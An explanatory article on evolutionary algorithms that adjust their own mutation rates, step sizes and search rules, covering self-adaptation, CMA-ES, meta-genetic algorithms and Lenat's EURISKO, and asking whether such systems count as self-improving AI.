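# Evolutionary algorithms that evolve their own mutation and search parameters, and whether they count as self-improving AI

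## How an evolutionary algorithm works and which of its parts can be made to change

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. Engineers and computer scientists use them on problems where they can score an answer but cannot calculate the best one directly, such as factory scheduling, engineering design or robot movement. The candidates may be strings of bits, lists of real numbers or computer programs. The method is loosely based on biology, as are terms such as population, mutation and generation.

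Someone has to decide how an evolutionary algorithm searches, for instance how much it changes each candidate. Since the 1960s, researchers have let the algorithm make some of these decisions. Early versions adjusted the size of their own mutations. Later ones evolved the rules of mutation, and since 2025 some systems have rewritten the program code that runs them. Whether any of this counts as self-improving AI depends on exactly how the systems work, which is easiest to see in a very small example.

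### One search, two generations

An evolutionary algorithm might search strings of eight bits with a fitness function (the procedure that scores a candidate) that counts the ones. The best string is 11111111, but the search is guided only by the scores. The algorithm keeps a population of two strings. In each generation it copies each string twice, flipping each bit with probability 1/8, so a copy has one changed bit on average. It then keeps the two highest scorers among the two parents and their four children.

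Suppose the run starts from 10110010, which scores 4, and 01100010, which scores 3. The next two generations might go like this:

| Generation | Parent | Bits flipped | Child | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110010 | 2nd | 11110010 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 10110010 | 1st | 00110010 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 01100010 | none | 01100010 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 01100010 | 5th, 8th | 01101011 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 11110010 | 7th | 11110000 | 4 | no |
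| 2 | 11110010 | 2nd, 3rd | 10010010 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 01101011 | 1st | 11101011 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 01101011 | 2nd | 00101011 | 4 | no |

After the second generation, the population holds the new string with six ones and one of the two parents that scored 5. Bits are flipped without regard to the score, and most flips lower it, so the search moves toward higher scores only because of selection.

Many algorithms also recombine parents. Joining the first half of 11110010 to the second half of 01101011 gives 11111011, which scores 7, higher than any candidate mutation produced here. Mutation and recombination are both variation operators, rules that make new candidates from old ones.

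### Why the mutation rate matters

The eight bits are the solution. The flip probability of 1/8, the number of parents (two) and the number of children (four) control the search and are not part of any solution. Such quantities are usually called strategy parameters. Researchers have most studied the mutation rate, which is the probability that each symbol of a candidate changes when the algorithm copies it.

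Suppose the search has set seven of the eight bits to one. It finishes when a copy flips the one wrong bit and leaves the other seven unchanged, which happens with probability p(1 − p)⁷ at mutation rate p. At p = 1/8 that probability is about 4.9 per cent, so the search needs about 20 copies on average. At p = 1/1000 it needs about 1,000, nearly all of them identical to the parent. At p = 1/2 every copy is a random string, so the search needs 256 on average, the same as random guessing.

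On longer strings, a mutation rate that is too high slows the search far more than one that is too low. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (Doerr and Doerr, 2018) gives a formula due to Carsten Witt for the simplest algorithm, with one parent and one child per generation, on problems where each bit adds a fixed weight to the score. With n bits and a mutation rate of c/n, the expected number of steps is close to (eᶜ/c) · n ln n, which is smallest when c = 1. A rate ten times lower than this makes the search about four times slower, and a rate ten times higher makes it about 800 times slower.

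A high rate can also stop progress. Lengler (2018), in *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions*, ran the same simple algorithm on a 10,000-bit problem. Turning a zero into a one always helps in this problem, but some bits count for much more than others at any moment, and the favoured bits keep changing. With c = 0.9, the search had 99.98 per cent of the bits right after 200,000 rounds. With c = 4, it had about 85 per cent right after 100,000 rounds and no more after 500,000. Each gain on the favoured bits came with damage to other bits, which selection accepted because those bits counted for less.

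A mutation rate of 1/n is not best for every problem. Kelley (2026), in *All Mutation Rates c/n for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that for every c of 1 or more there is a problem whose best fixed rate is arbitrarily close to c/n. The proof uses problems where the search follows a long path one bit at a time and must then flip k particular bits at once. A rate of about 1/n is best for the path and k/n is best for the final jump, so adjusting the path's length can place the best overall rate anywhere between them.

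The best mutation rate p can also change within a single run. If the score is the number of ones before the first zero, a string with i leading ones improves only when a copy keeps all of them and flips the next bit. The probability of this is p(1 − p)ⁱ, which is highest at p = 1/(i + 1), so the ideal rate falls as the search advances. Doerr and Doerr report that a search following this falling rate needs about 0.68n² steps, compared with 0.77n² for the best constant rate. This is a modest saving of around 12 per cent, and it requires someone to have worked out the formula beforehand.

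### Four ways of setting a parameter

*Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, 1999) sorts the ways of setting a parameter into four categories that the field still uses: tuning before the run, a preset schedule, adaptive control and self-adaptation. A mutation rate for 100-bit strings can illustrate all four.

Tuning means finding a good value beforehand and keeping it for the whole run. It has produced inconsistent advice. Kenneth De Jong recommended a mutation rate of 0.001, John Grefenstette used one genetic algorithm to tune another and got 0.01, and Heinz Mühlenbein derived 1/L for a string of L bits. For a 100-bit string, Grefenstette's and Mühlenbein's rates are the same, while De Jong's leaves about nine in ten copies unchanged. Tuning is also slow, because parameters interact and there are too many combinations to try them all.

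A preset schedule changes the mutation rate during the run without using feedback from the search. Thomas Bäck and Martin Schütz used p(t) = 1 / (2 + (L − 2)·t/T), where L is the number of bits, t is the number of evaluations so far and T is the total allowed. With 100 bits and 1,000 evaluations, the rate starts at 0.5, drops to 0.085 after 100 evaluations and 0.02 after 500, and ends at 0.01. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) describes a different schedule, in which Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener cycled the rate through 1/n, 2/n, 4/n and so on up to just under 1/2, where n is the number of bits. Jansen and Wegener constructed a problem on which this cycle clearly beats every constant rate. Eiben and colleagues called such schedules "deterministic" control, but conceded that the word was a poor choice because a schedule can include random changes.

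In adaptive control, a fixed rule adjusts a parameter according to how the search is progressing. The classic example is the 1/5 success rule, which Ingo Rechenberg devised for step sizes, the real-valued counterpart of mutation rates. Applied to the 100-bit string, the rule uses the share of recent mutations that produced a child better than its parent. If more than one in five did, the mutation rate rises, say from 0.01 to 0.0118; if fewer did, it falls to 0.0085. The reasoning is that when mutations succeed often, the search can make larger changes.

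That reasoning fails on some problems. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas (2026) tested rules of this type on a 50-bit problem where the score rises until only two zeros remain, and can then improve only if exactly those two bits are flipped together. The algorithm flipped a chosen number of bits at each step. After repeated failures, the rules cut that number to one and got stuck there, failing in all 100 runs of 10,000 steps. The researchers then had a language model write a short program that predicts the effect of each possible number of flips. A search that chose the number with the best prediction succeeded in all 100 runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the language model received a mathematical description of the problem and a table of results from earlier runs. A hand-written rule that used the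 known width of the gap (two bits) succeeded in 99 runs.

Adjusting a parameter using feedback also does not guarantee better results than a sensible constant. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes a small test of step-size control on four standard functions. The average relative improvement was 0.417 with a fixed step size, 0.343 with a controller trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and 0.511 with the best language model.

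In self-adaptation, each candidate carries its own strategy parameters and passes them to its children along with the solution. Bäck attached a mutation rate to every bit string, mutated that rate first, and then used the new rate to mutate the rest of the string. Case and Lehre (2020), in *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure*, use a simpler version, which multiplies the inherited rate by a factor either above or below 1. If those factors are 2 and 1/2, a parent with rate 0.01 has children with rates of 0.02 or 0.005, and each child's 100 bits flip at its new rate. The fitness function scores only the 100 bits, so a rate spreads through the population because the strings that carry it survive. For real-valued step sizes, the usual counterpart is a log-normal rule.

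This removes the hand-written rule for raising and lowering the rate, but the designer still makes some choices by hand. In Case and Lehre's algorithm, the two factors and the odds of applying each are constants. In *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016), the mutation rate also evolves, but the rate at which it mutates is fixed before the run. That rate could evolve too, but this would require another constant one level up.

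### Keeping the parents or discarding them

In the eight-bit example, parents competed with their children, so the best string could never disappear. This is elitist selection, usually written (μ+λ), in which the best μ survive from a pool of μ parents and λ children. Comma selection, written (μ,λ), is non-elitist because it discards all the parents and replaces them with the best μ children. In the second generation in the table, it would have kept the child that scored 6 and one that scored 4. Without the child that scored 6, the best score in the population would have fallen from 5 to 4.

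Elitism therefore allows higher mutation rates. *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly* (2011) makes this point about a genetic algorithm that keeps its fittest members unchanged. Higher rates let the algorithm explore faster, and it does not lose the location of the best peak found so far.

Comma selection, unlike elitist selection, needs each parent to have enough children to preserve good strings. At a mutation rate of 1/n, a long string is copied unchanged with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. If parents have fewer than e children on average, roughly 2.7, each leaves less than one intact copy on average, and good strings die out faster than selection can multiply them. Doerr (2020), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, recounts Per Kristian Lehre's proof that below this threshold the search takes exponential time on any bit-string problem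 without a vast number of optimal solutions. More children per parent allow a higher mutation rate. With ten, the limit is about ln 10, or an average of 2.3 flips per copy.

Doerr proved that, over a wide range of settings, comma selection gives no real advantage in running time on the standard test problem for escaping local optima, which are points that beat all their neighbours without being the best overall. People often use comma selection in the hope that letting the population get worse will help it escape them. Self-adaptive algorithms usually use it for another reason. Under elitist selection, the population may fill up with good strings that carry bad mutation rates. Nearly all their children are then worse and get rejected, so the bad rates stay. Comma selection can accept a slightly worse string with a better rate. Doerr found this argument plausible but knew of no rigorous demonstration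 of it.

### Four questions for any self-adjusting system

A search that adjusts itself improves something, but whether it counts as self-improving AI depends on which of several competing definitions of recursive self-improvement is used. Four questions are therefore more useful than the label.

Eiben and colleagues list six components of an evolutionary algorithm: the representation of candidates, the fitness function, the variation operators, the selection of parents, the choice of survivors, and the population. A designer can let any of them change and keep the rest fixed. For newer systems, the list must also include program code and the weights of a language model.

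A search may end with a well-adjusted mutation rate as well as a good solution. It matters whether that adjustment outlasts the run, so that the next search starts from the adjusted rate rather than the default.

A better mutation rate helps the search find better strings, but it doesn't necessarily help the search find better mutation rates. Gains can compound only if a change to the search also helps it find further improvements to the search itself.

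When a candidate carries its own evolving mutation rate, its score does not depend on that rate, so it can gain only by being a better solution. Eiben and colleagues contrast this with problems that have constraints, where the score to be minimised is the objective plus a weight W times a penalty for each violation. If W is also part of the candidate, evolution can "cheat", as they put it, because a candidate can improve its score by shrinking W while still breaking the constraints. As of 1999, they knew of no one who had tried evolving W in this way.

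## Step sizes that evolve with the solution, 1965 to 2001

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm for candidates made of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. It mutates a candidate by adding a random amount to each number. The standard deviation of these amounts is called the step size, σ. It matters as much as the mutation rate does for bit strings.

Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies in 1963 as students at the Technical University of Berlin, and at first applied them to physical objects. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes the decisive test, in June 1964, on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The students changed all the plate's settings at once by random, mostly small amounts, and went back to the old settings if the new ones were worse. This worked better than adjusting one setting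 at a time or following an estimated gradient. Schwefel later evolved a nozzle in which hot water flashes into steam, varying both the number of sections and their diameters. The best shape looked so strange that it took a while for anyone to understand why it worked.

In his 1965 diploma thesis, Schwefel studied the method on a two-dimensional ridge, using mutations that moved in discrete steps. He found that the search could get stuck at points where every neighbouring position was worse and the jump needed to escape was very improbable. This led to continuous variables and normally distributed mutations, which can in principle produce a jump of any size, although how often they produce a useful one depends on σ.

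### Why a best step size exists

In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg calculated how fast the simplest strategy, with one parent and one child, advances on two test functions. One was the sphere function, where a point's score is its distance R from the optimum in n dimensions, and lower is better.

Put the optimum at the origin. The child of a parent at x lands at x + σz, where z is a list of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution. If u is the part of z that points towards the optimum, the child's squared distance is

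R² − 2σRu + σ²‖z‖².

For large n, ‖z‖² is close to n, so the distance falls by about σu − nσ²/(2R). The first term is the useful part of the move. The second is the distance lost by moving sideways in all the other dimensions, which on a sphere almost always leads away from the optimum. This loss grows with the square of σ, while the useful part grows only in proportion to σ.

Multiplying by n/R and writing s = σn/R turns the gain into su − s²/2. The child replaces its parent only if the gain is positive, which requires u > s/2. Averaging over u, with failures counted as zero, gives the normalised progress per generation:

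s·exp(−s²/8)/√(2π) − (s²/2)(1 − Φ(s/2)).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and 1 − Φ(s/2) is the probability that a child is better than its parent. For n = 100 and R = 10, the formula gives these values:

| σ compared with the best | σ | s | Children that improve | Normalised progress | Generations to halve R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten times too small | 0.012 | 0.12 | 48% | 0.05 | 1,500 |
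| three times too small | 0.041 | 0.41 | 42% | 0.12 | 560 |
| best | 0.12 | 1.22 | 27% | 0.20 | 340 |
| three times too large | 0.37 | 3.67 | 3% | 0.05 | 1,400 |
| ten times too large | 1.2 | 12.2 | almost none | almost 0 | practically never |

The last column assumes that σ shrinks along with R. With very small steps, nearly half the children are better than their parent, but only slightly. With large steps, almost every child is worse. Steps that are too large do more harm than steps that are too small by the same factor, and a step three times too large is about as bad as one ten times too small.

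Rechenberg called the range of step sizes that give useful progress the evolution window. On the sphere, progress is at least half its maximum when s lies between about 0.3 and 2.8. This corresponds to σ between 0.03 and 0.28 at R = 10, and between 0.003 and 0.028 at R = 1. The two ranges do not overlap. A step size that was ideal at the start is ten times too large once the search has covered nine-tenths of the distance, so σ has to keep shrinking in proportion to R.

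### The one-fifth success rule

A search on a real problem cannot measure R, but it can count how many children improve on their parents. On the sphere, 27 per cent of children improve at the best step size, whatever n is.

Rechenberg's other test function was a corridor. The score rises along one direction, and a child fails if it lands outside the walls in any other direction. Half of all children move forward, and for large n the chance of staying within all the walls is about e⁻ᵗ, where t is proportional to nσ divided by the corridor's width. Progress is proportional to t·e⁻ᵗ, which is highest at t = 1, where the success rate is 1/(2e), or about 18 per cent.

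The sphere and the corridor have little in common, but their best success rates lie on either side of one-fifth, so Rechenberg's success rule uses one-fifth as a compromise threshold. A success rate of exactly one-fifth corresponds to s = 1.68 on the sphere, where progress is 93 per cent of the maximum. On the corridor, progress is above 99 per cent of the maximum.

The rule needs enough children to estimate the success rate. The estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 children but about 13 with ten, which is too large to distinguish a rate of 27 per cent from one of 18. If each adjustment changes σ by the factor of 0.85 used earlier for bit strings, correcting a threefold error in σ takes seven adjustments, or 700 children at 100 per adjustment.

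The rule also relies on smaller steps succeeding more often. At the top of a sharp ridge, fewer than one direction in five may lead upward, however small the step. The rule then keeps shrinking σ until the search stops short of the optimum, a failure known as premature convergence. Because the rule controls only one number, it cannot make steps longer in one direction than in another.

### Putting the step size inside the candidate

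In his 1973 book *Evolutionsstrategie*, Rechenberg also proposed letting σ evolve along with the solution. Meyer-Nieberg (2007), in *Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, reports that Rechenberg compared such a "learning population" with the one-fifth rule on the sphere and the corridor. The learning population converged faster and also worked where the rule was unsuitable.

The idea had an American precedent in 1967, when Reed, Toombs and Barricelli evolved strategies for a simplified poker game. Half of each player's genome held strategy parameters, such as the probability of mutation. In a version of the game with a known best strategy, the evolved players came close to it.

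Schwefel introduced the form of self-adaptation that became standard in 1974. Each child first gets a new step size and then uses it to mutate the solution:

σ′ = σ·exp(τN(0,1))

x′ = x + σ′N(0,I)

N(0,1) is one standard normal draw, and N(0,I) is a separate draw for each coordinate. The constant τ, called the learning rate, is usually set near 1/√n. For n = 100, τ is 0.1, and about two-thirds of children have a step size within roughly 10 per cent of their parent's. Multiplying σ by this random factor keeps it positive and is as likely to double it as to halve it. This is called the log-normal rule because the logarithm of σ′ is normally distributed.

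The exact distribution of the random factor that changes σ matters little. David Fogel independently used σ′ = σ(1 + αN(0,1)) in evolutionary programming, a related American method. Meyer-Nieberg notes that this rule and the log-normal one give similar results when their constants are small. A simpler version multiplies or divides σ by a fixed factor, with equal probability.

The order in which the solution and its step size σ mutate matters. If the solution mutates first, the child's score depends on the parent's σ, but the child passes on a new σ′ that did not affect that score. With a single parent, all the children in a generation would then have used the same step size, so selection could not favour a better one. The surviving σ′ would be chosen at random, and σ would drift without direction.

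### Discarding the parents, and how long a correction takes

Schwefel noticed that an early strategy, which made one child at a time and removed the worst member of the population, tended to reduce the step size σ whether or not this was appropriate. Partly for this reason, he introduced comma selection, which discards all the parents. Colleagues had already thought it wasteful to breed from anything but the best candidate, and throwing away good solutions seemed absurd to them.

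The sphere calculation shows the benefit of discarding the parent. With one parent and ten children, the best of ten draws of u averages 1.54, so normalised progress is 1.54s − s²/2 per generation. This peaks at 1.18, when s = 1.54, and turns negative above s = 3.1. Above that, even the best child is usually worse than its parent, but it tends to be one with a smaller step size, so selection reduces σ. Under elitist selection, the parent could survive with its oversized σ.

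Comma selection makes less progress from the same number of children. Ten children together gain 1.18, whereas ten successive generations of the one-parent, one-child strategy gain about 2.0 at the best step size. But a computer with ten processors can score all ten children at once. Schwefel made this argument in the 1970s, when hardly any experts expected commercial parallel computers before the end of the century.

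Self-adaptation corrects errors slowly, because a child's rank depends much more on its random draw u than on its small change in σ. For one parent and ten children on the sphere, ln σ changes by about τ²(1.71 − 1.54s) per generation on average, where 1.71 is the average square of the best draw, minus one. The distance R also shrinks, so with n = 100 and τ = 0.1, ln s changes by (1.71 − s²/2)/100 per generation.

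On average, s stops changing at 1.85, where progress is 96 per cent of the maximum. If σ starts at a third of the corresponding value, it takes about 100 generations, by the formula, to come within 10 per cent of that value. If it starts at three times the value, it takes about 50. Correction is slow because a factor of three is 11 standard deviations of a single mutation of ln σ, and selection only slightly favours mutations in the right direction. Hans-Georg Beyer showed more generally that the correction time is proportional to 1/τ². With τ = 1/√n, a problem with ten times as many dimensions therefore needs about ten times as many generations.

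A smaller τ performs worse on the sphere. At τ = 0.05, σ shrinks too slowly to keep up with the falling distance to the optimum, s settles near 2.6, and the search makes only half the progress it could. A larger τ lets σ keep up but makes it fluctuate more.

### One step size per coordinate, and correlated mutations

A single step size σ works badly when coordinates have different scales. Suppose the search is minimising x₁² + 10,000x₂². A step that suits x₁ is 100 times too long for x₂, so the search has to take tiny steps in both and makes slow progress along x₁.

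Schwefel's remedy was to give every coordinate its own step size. The usual rule is

σᵢ′ = σᵢ·exp(τ′N(0,1) + τNᵢ(0,1)).

The first draw is the same for all coordinates, so the step sizes can grow or shrink together. The second is separate for each coordinate and changes the step sizes relative to one another. The recommended constants are proportional to 1/√(2n) and 1/√(2√n), which are about 0.07 and 0.22 for n = 100. Beyer and Schwefel warn that if the population is small and selection is strong, the search tends to become confined to a few dimensions.

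Separate step sizes do not help when a narrow valley runs diagonally between the coordinates, because progress then requires changing several coordinates together. Schwefel therefore added rotation angles, which tilt the distribution of mutations. Each angle mutates by a normal draw with a standard deviation of 0.0873 radians, or 5 degrees. There is one angle for every pair of coordinates, so a solution of only 100 numbers has 4,950 angles and 100 step sizes that must evolve with it.

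Schwefel studied these correlated mutations as early as 1975 but did not publish them until about 1980. Researchers made little use of them, which Beyer and Schwefel blame on slow computers, a lack of theory and a preference for very small populations.

### Why inherited step sizes are noisy

Selection acts on where a child lands, which depends on both its step size and its random draw. Suppose one child inherits a σᵢ 25 per cent above its parent's but draws 0.2 for that coordinate, so it moves by 0.25 of the parent's step size. Its sibling has a σᵢ 20 per cent below the parent's but draws 1.5, so it moves by 1.2. If a short move is better, selection keeps the first child and its larger step size, even though smaller step sizes make short moves more likely.

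Such errors average out only over many generations. In the sphere example with ten children, s keeps fluctuating after it reaches its proper level, and about a third of the time it is off by a factor of nearly 1.5 or more. With τ = 1/√n, these errors do not shrink as n grows. Meyer-Nieberg reports that these fluctuations always keep progress in experiments below the theoretical maximum.

Many evolution strategies use recombination, which averages several good children to make the next starting point. This raises the best step size, because the children's useful movements are similar and survive the averaging, while their sideways movements are mostly independent and partly cancel. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the best step size on the sphere as about μR/n when a strategy averages μ selected children with equal weights. With four selected children, s is therefore about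 4, more than three times the best value for one parent and one child.

At that step size, only 2.3 per cent of children land closer to the optimum than their starting point, so a generation of 16 usually contains none. Yet the average of the best four children has a normalised progress of about 2.8, which for n = 100 and R = 10 reduces the distance to the optimum from 10 to about 9.7.

Self-adaptation cannot take proper advantage of this because it selects step sizes by how individual children perform before any averaging, and individual children do better with smaller steps. According to Meyer-Nieberg, this mismatch is why self-adaptive strategies with averaging are sensitive to the choice of τ.

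In 1994 Andreas Ostermeier, Andreas Gawelczyk and Nikolaus Hansen proposed to "derandomise" step-size control. Their method calculates a new σ from the steps that selection favoured, instead of mutating σ at random and leaving selection to sort the results. Hansen and Ostermeier developed this into the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which they described in full in 2001.

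### How CMA-ES calculates its mutations

CMA-ES has one normal distribution for the whole population, with a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. The matrix stores how much the mutations vary in each coordinate and how far the coordinates vary together. In each generation the algorithm draws λ candidates,

xₖ = m + σN(0,C),

ranks them by score and updates all three parts of the distribution.

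The new centre is a weighted average of the best μ candidates:

m′ = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

The weights wᵢ add up to one and the best candidate gets the largest. A common choice of μ is about half of λ.

To set σ, the algorithm keeps a running sum of the centre's recent movements, called an evolution path. Six steps of length 1 in the same direction add up to a path of length 6. If each is at right angles to the others, the length is √6, or about 2.4, and if they alternate back and forth it is zero. A long path means the search could have covered the same ground in fewer, larger steps, so σ should rise. A short path means the steps are cancelling each other out, so σ should fall. The formulas are

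p′ = (1 − c)p + √(c(2 − c)μₑ)·C^(−1/2)(m′ − m)/σ

σ′ = σ·exp[(c/d)(‖p′‖/E‖N(0,I)‖ − 1)].

The constant c sets how quickly old steps fade from the path, and d, which is close to 1, damps the changes in σ. The effective number of parents, μₑ, is 1/Σwᵢ². Multiplying by C^(−1/2) removes the current stretching of the distribution, so steps in all directions count equally. E‖N(0,I)‖ is the path's average length under random selection, about √n. With c = 0.06 and d = 1, a path 20 per cent longer than that average raises σ by 1.2 per cent.

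The path follows the centre, so it registers the benefit of averaging that self-adaptation misses. It also needs no random changes to σ.

The covariance matrix changes so that steps like the recent successful ones become more likely:

C′ = (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁qqᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ is the step that produced the i-th best candidate, measured from the old centre, and q is a second evolution path, computed without the C^(−1/2) correction. The first term lets old information fade. The second stretches the distribution along the direction the centre has been moving, and the third stretches it along the current generation's successful steps. Current versions also use negative weights for the worst candidates, which makes similar steps less likely.

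Hansen gives a two-dimensional example of one such update. The distribution starts as a circle, the successful step is (−0.59, −2.2) and its weight in the update is 0.17. The update makes the standard deviation 31 per cent larger along that step and 9 per cent smaller at right angles to it. After many updates, the distribution lines up with the valley the search is following.

In the earlier example, x₁² + 10,000x₂², C should end up making steps in x₂ 100 times shorter than steps in x₁. Searching the narrow valley is then equivalent to searching a sphere. In general, on smooth bowl-shaped (convex-quadratic) functions, C approaches a constant multiple of the inverse Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the function's curvature. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the inverse Hessian from gradients, whereas CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates. Hansen cites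 strong experimental evidence that the inverse Hessian is the best choice for C, but notes that a rigorous proof is missing.

The two updates work at very different speeds. For n = 100, C has 5,050 independent entries and the recommended c₁ is about 2/n², or 0.0002, so this term alone takes about 5,000 generations to replace most of the old information. On functions with one long axis, the second path reduces the number of evaluations needed to learn a good C to roughly a multiple of n. The overall step size, σ, has to change even faster than that, so it has a separate rule. Hansen calculates that for the best performance on the sphere, σ has to shrink by a factor of about 1.28 every n evaluations.

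### Less evolution, more calculation

CMA-ES grew out of self-adaptation, and the title of the 2001 paper, *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, still uses the word. But candidates in CMA-ES carry no strategy parameters, and σ and C are not inherited, mutated or selected. Eiben and colleagues' classification therefore places it under adaptive control, along with the one-fifth rule. Peter Angeline had made a similar distinction in 1995 between "absolute" update rules, which someone fixes in advance, and "empirical" ones, which themselves evolve.

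For n = 100, the matrix has exactly as many adjustable numbers as Schwefel's step sizes and angles together. CMA-ES therefore changes as much about its mutations as the most ambitious form of self-adaptation did, but it uses formulas that people wrote, and those formulas and their constants stay the same throughout. Hansen found a good setting for c₂ by experiments on the sphere, and it worked on every noise-free function he had tried. A better matrix leads to better steps, which provide better information about the matrix, but this doesn't improve the way the algorithm learns. A new run normally starts from a circular distribution.

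According to Hansen, the move to calculation reduced the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on badly scaled or strongly coupled problems. Meyer-Nieberg cites a comparison by Dirk Arnold and A. MacLeod of several ways to control σ on ridge functions with noisy scores, in which self-adaptation performed worst. But Hansen concedes that the path-length rule fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when scores are very noisy. The rule also does not stop the search from ending in a local optimum.

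In 2007 Meyer-Nieberg described CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolutionary algorithms for real-valued problems. Researchers are still working on it. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a framework for modern evolution strategies, and *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (2026) addresses when to end a run. These papers don't establish how CMA-ES ranks against other optimisers today, so the 2007 assessment can't be assumed to still hold.

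Hansen recommends CMA-ES where gradient-based methods fail because the function is rugged, noisy or full of local optima. Problem size also restricts its use. With a million variables, the covariance matrix would have about 500 billion independent entries, though limited-memory versions have avoided storing it in full since 2014.

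## Programs that evolve their own rules of variation, 1976 to 2016

Self-adaptation and CMA-ES adjust the size and direction of mutations, but their designers fixed the rule that every mutation is a normally distributed random step. Other researchers tried to evolve the rules themselves, which requires a system to score ways of searching as well as solutions. The most direct method is to run a whole search with each candidate rule or setting and measure how well that search performs.

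### One genetic algorithm tuning another

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that traditionally works on bit strings and uses recombination as well as mutation. In *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms*, Grefenstette (1986) used one genetic algorithm to tune another. In this kind of meta-genetic algorithm, each candidate in the outer algorithm is a list of settings for the inner one, such as population size, mutation rate and crossover rate (the probability that two parents recombine). The outer algorithm scores each list by running a complete inner search with those settings, then recombines and mutates the lists that did best.

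The settings credited to Grefenstette combine his mutation rate of 0.01 with a population of 30 and a crossover rate of 0.9. A guide from Georgia Tech calls them the second most popular set, typically used when scoring takes so much computation that the population has to be small.

The tuning itself takes a lot of computation. An outer population of 50 settings that evolves for 20 generations needs 1,000 inner searches, or 5 million evaluations if each search uses 5,000. At one second per evaluation, a single search takes 83 minutes and the tuning takes 58 days. This is worthwhile only if people reuse the settings on many later problems that resemble the ones used for tuning. Inner searches also depend on chance, so a poor setting can get a good score by luck. Averaging ten runs of each setting would cut this random error by about two-thirds but raise the total to 50 million evaluations.

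The outer algorithm has its own population size, crossover rate and mutation rate. A third genetic algorithm could tune those, but each of its 1,000 tests would be a complete tuning run of 5 million evaluations, for a total of 5 billion. Every further level multiplies the number of evaluations by 1,000, and someone still has to choose the settings at the top. Researchers have since tried to avoid this regress by letting a learned optimiser train itself.

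Epitropakis, Plagianakos and Vrahatis, in *Evolutionary Adaptation of the Differential Evolution Control Parameters*, found a way to run two levels of evolution with much less computation. Differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm for real numbers, typically makes a mutant by taking the difference between two candidates, multiplying it by a constant F and adding the result to a third. Their outer algorithm evolves six values of F. The inner population evolves for one generation with each value, and its best score becomes the score of that F. The inner search never restarts, so the tuning happens during the run. But the comparison is unfair because values tested later start from a population that earlier values have already improved.

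The same scheme failed for the recombination constant, which sets how many of a new candidate's numbers come from the mutant. The evolved values spread over the whole permitted range, and the search often missed the optimum. Epitropakis and colleagues therefore drew this constant at random from a narrow range around 0.6. They fixed the outer algorithm's two constants by hand, at 0.5 and 0.7.

### EURISKO, whose heuristics could modify heuristics

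In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on EURISKO, a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as set theory, circuit design and games. It applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb that each have a condition and an action. EURISKO had no fixed cycle of generations, so it is not a standard evolutionary algorithm, but it too relied on variation and selection.

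Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself. One heuristic, H12, had been used many times. Another recommended generalising anything with a long record of success, so EURISKO copied H12 and replaced an AND in the copy's condition with an OR. The copy passed the quick first check for relevance much more often than H12 but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a condition. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and eventually kept two.

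Every concept and heuristic in EURISKO had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with results and influenced what the program worked on next. In a wargame about fleets of spaceships, energy guns started at 500, but their worth fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. A separate number recorded how useful the entry for energy guns had been to EURISKO's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons and got little from them.

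In the wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 parameters. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to what most human players used. EURISKO mutated the fleets, randomly at first, and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles and, if several survived, built new fleets to decide between them. The surviving rules then restricted later mutations.

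After some 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, mostly small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, this fleet lost about 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's. Several opponents resigned after a round or two, and EURISKO won. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. One of its general heuristics from the first year, that the best choice in this game is usually nearly extreme, still helped. EURISKO thus carried what it had learned about searching for fleets over to a new problem, unlike an algorithm that discards its evolved step size before the next run.

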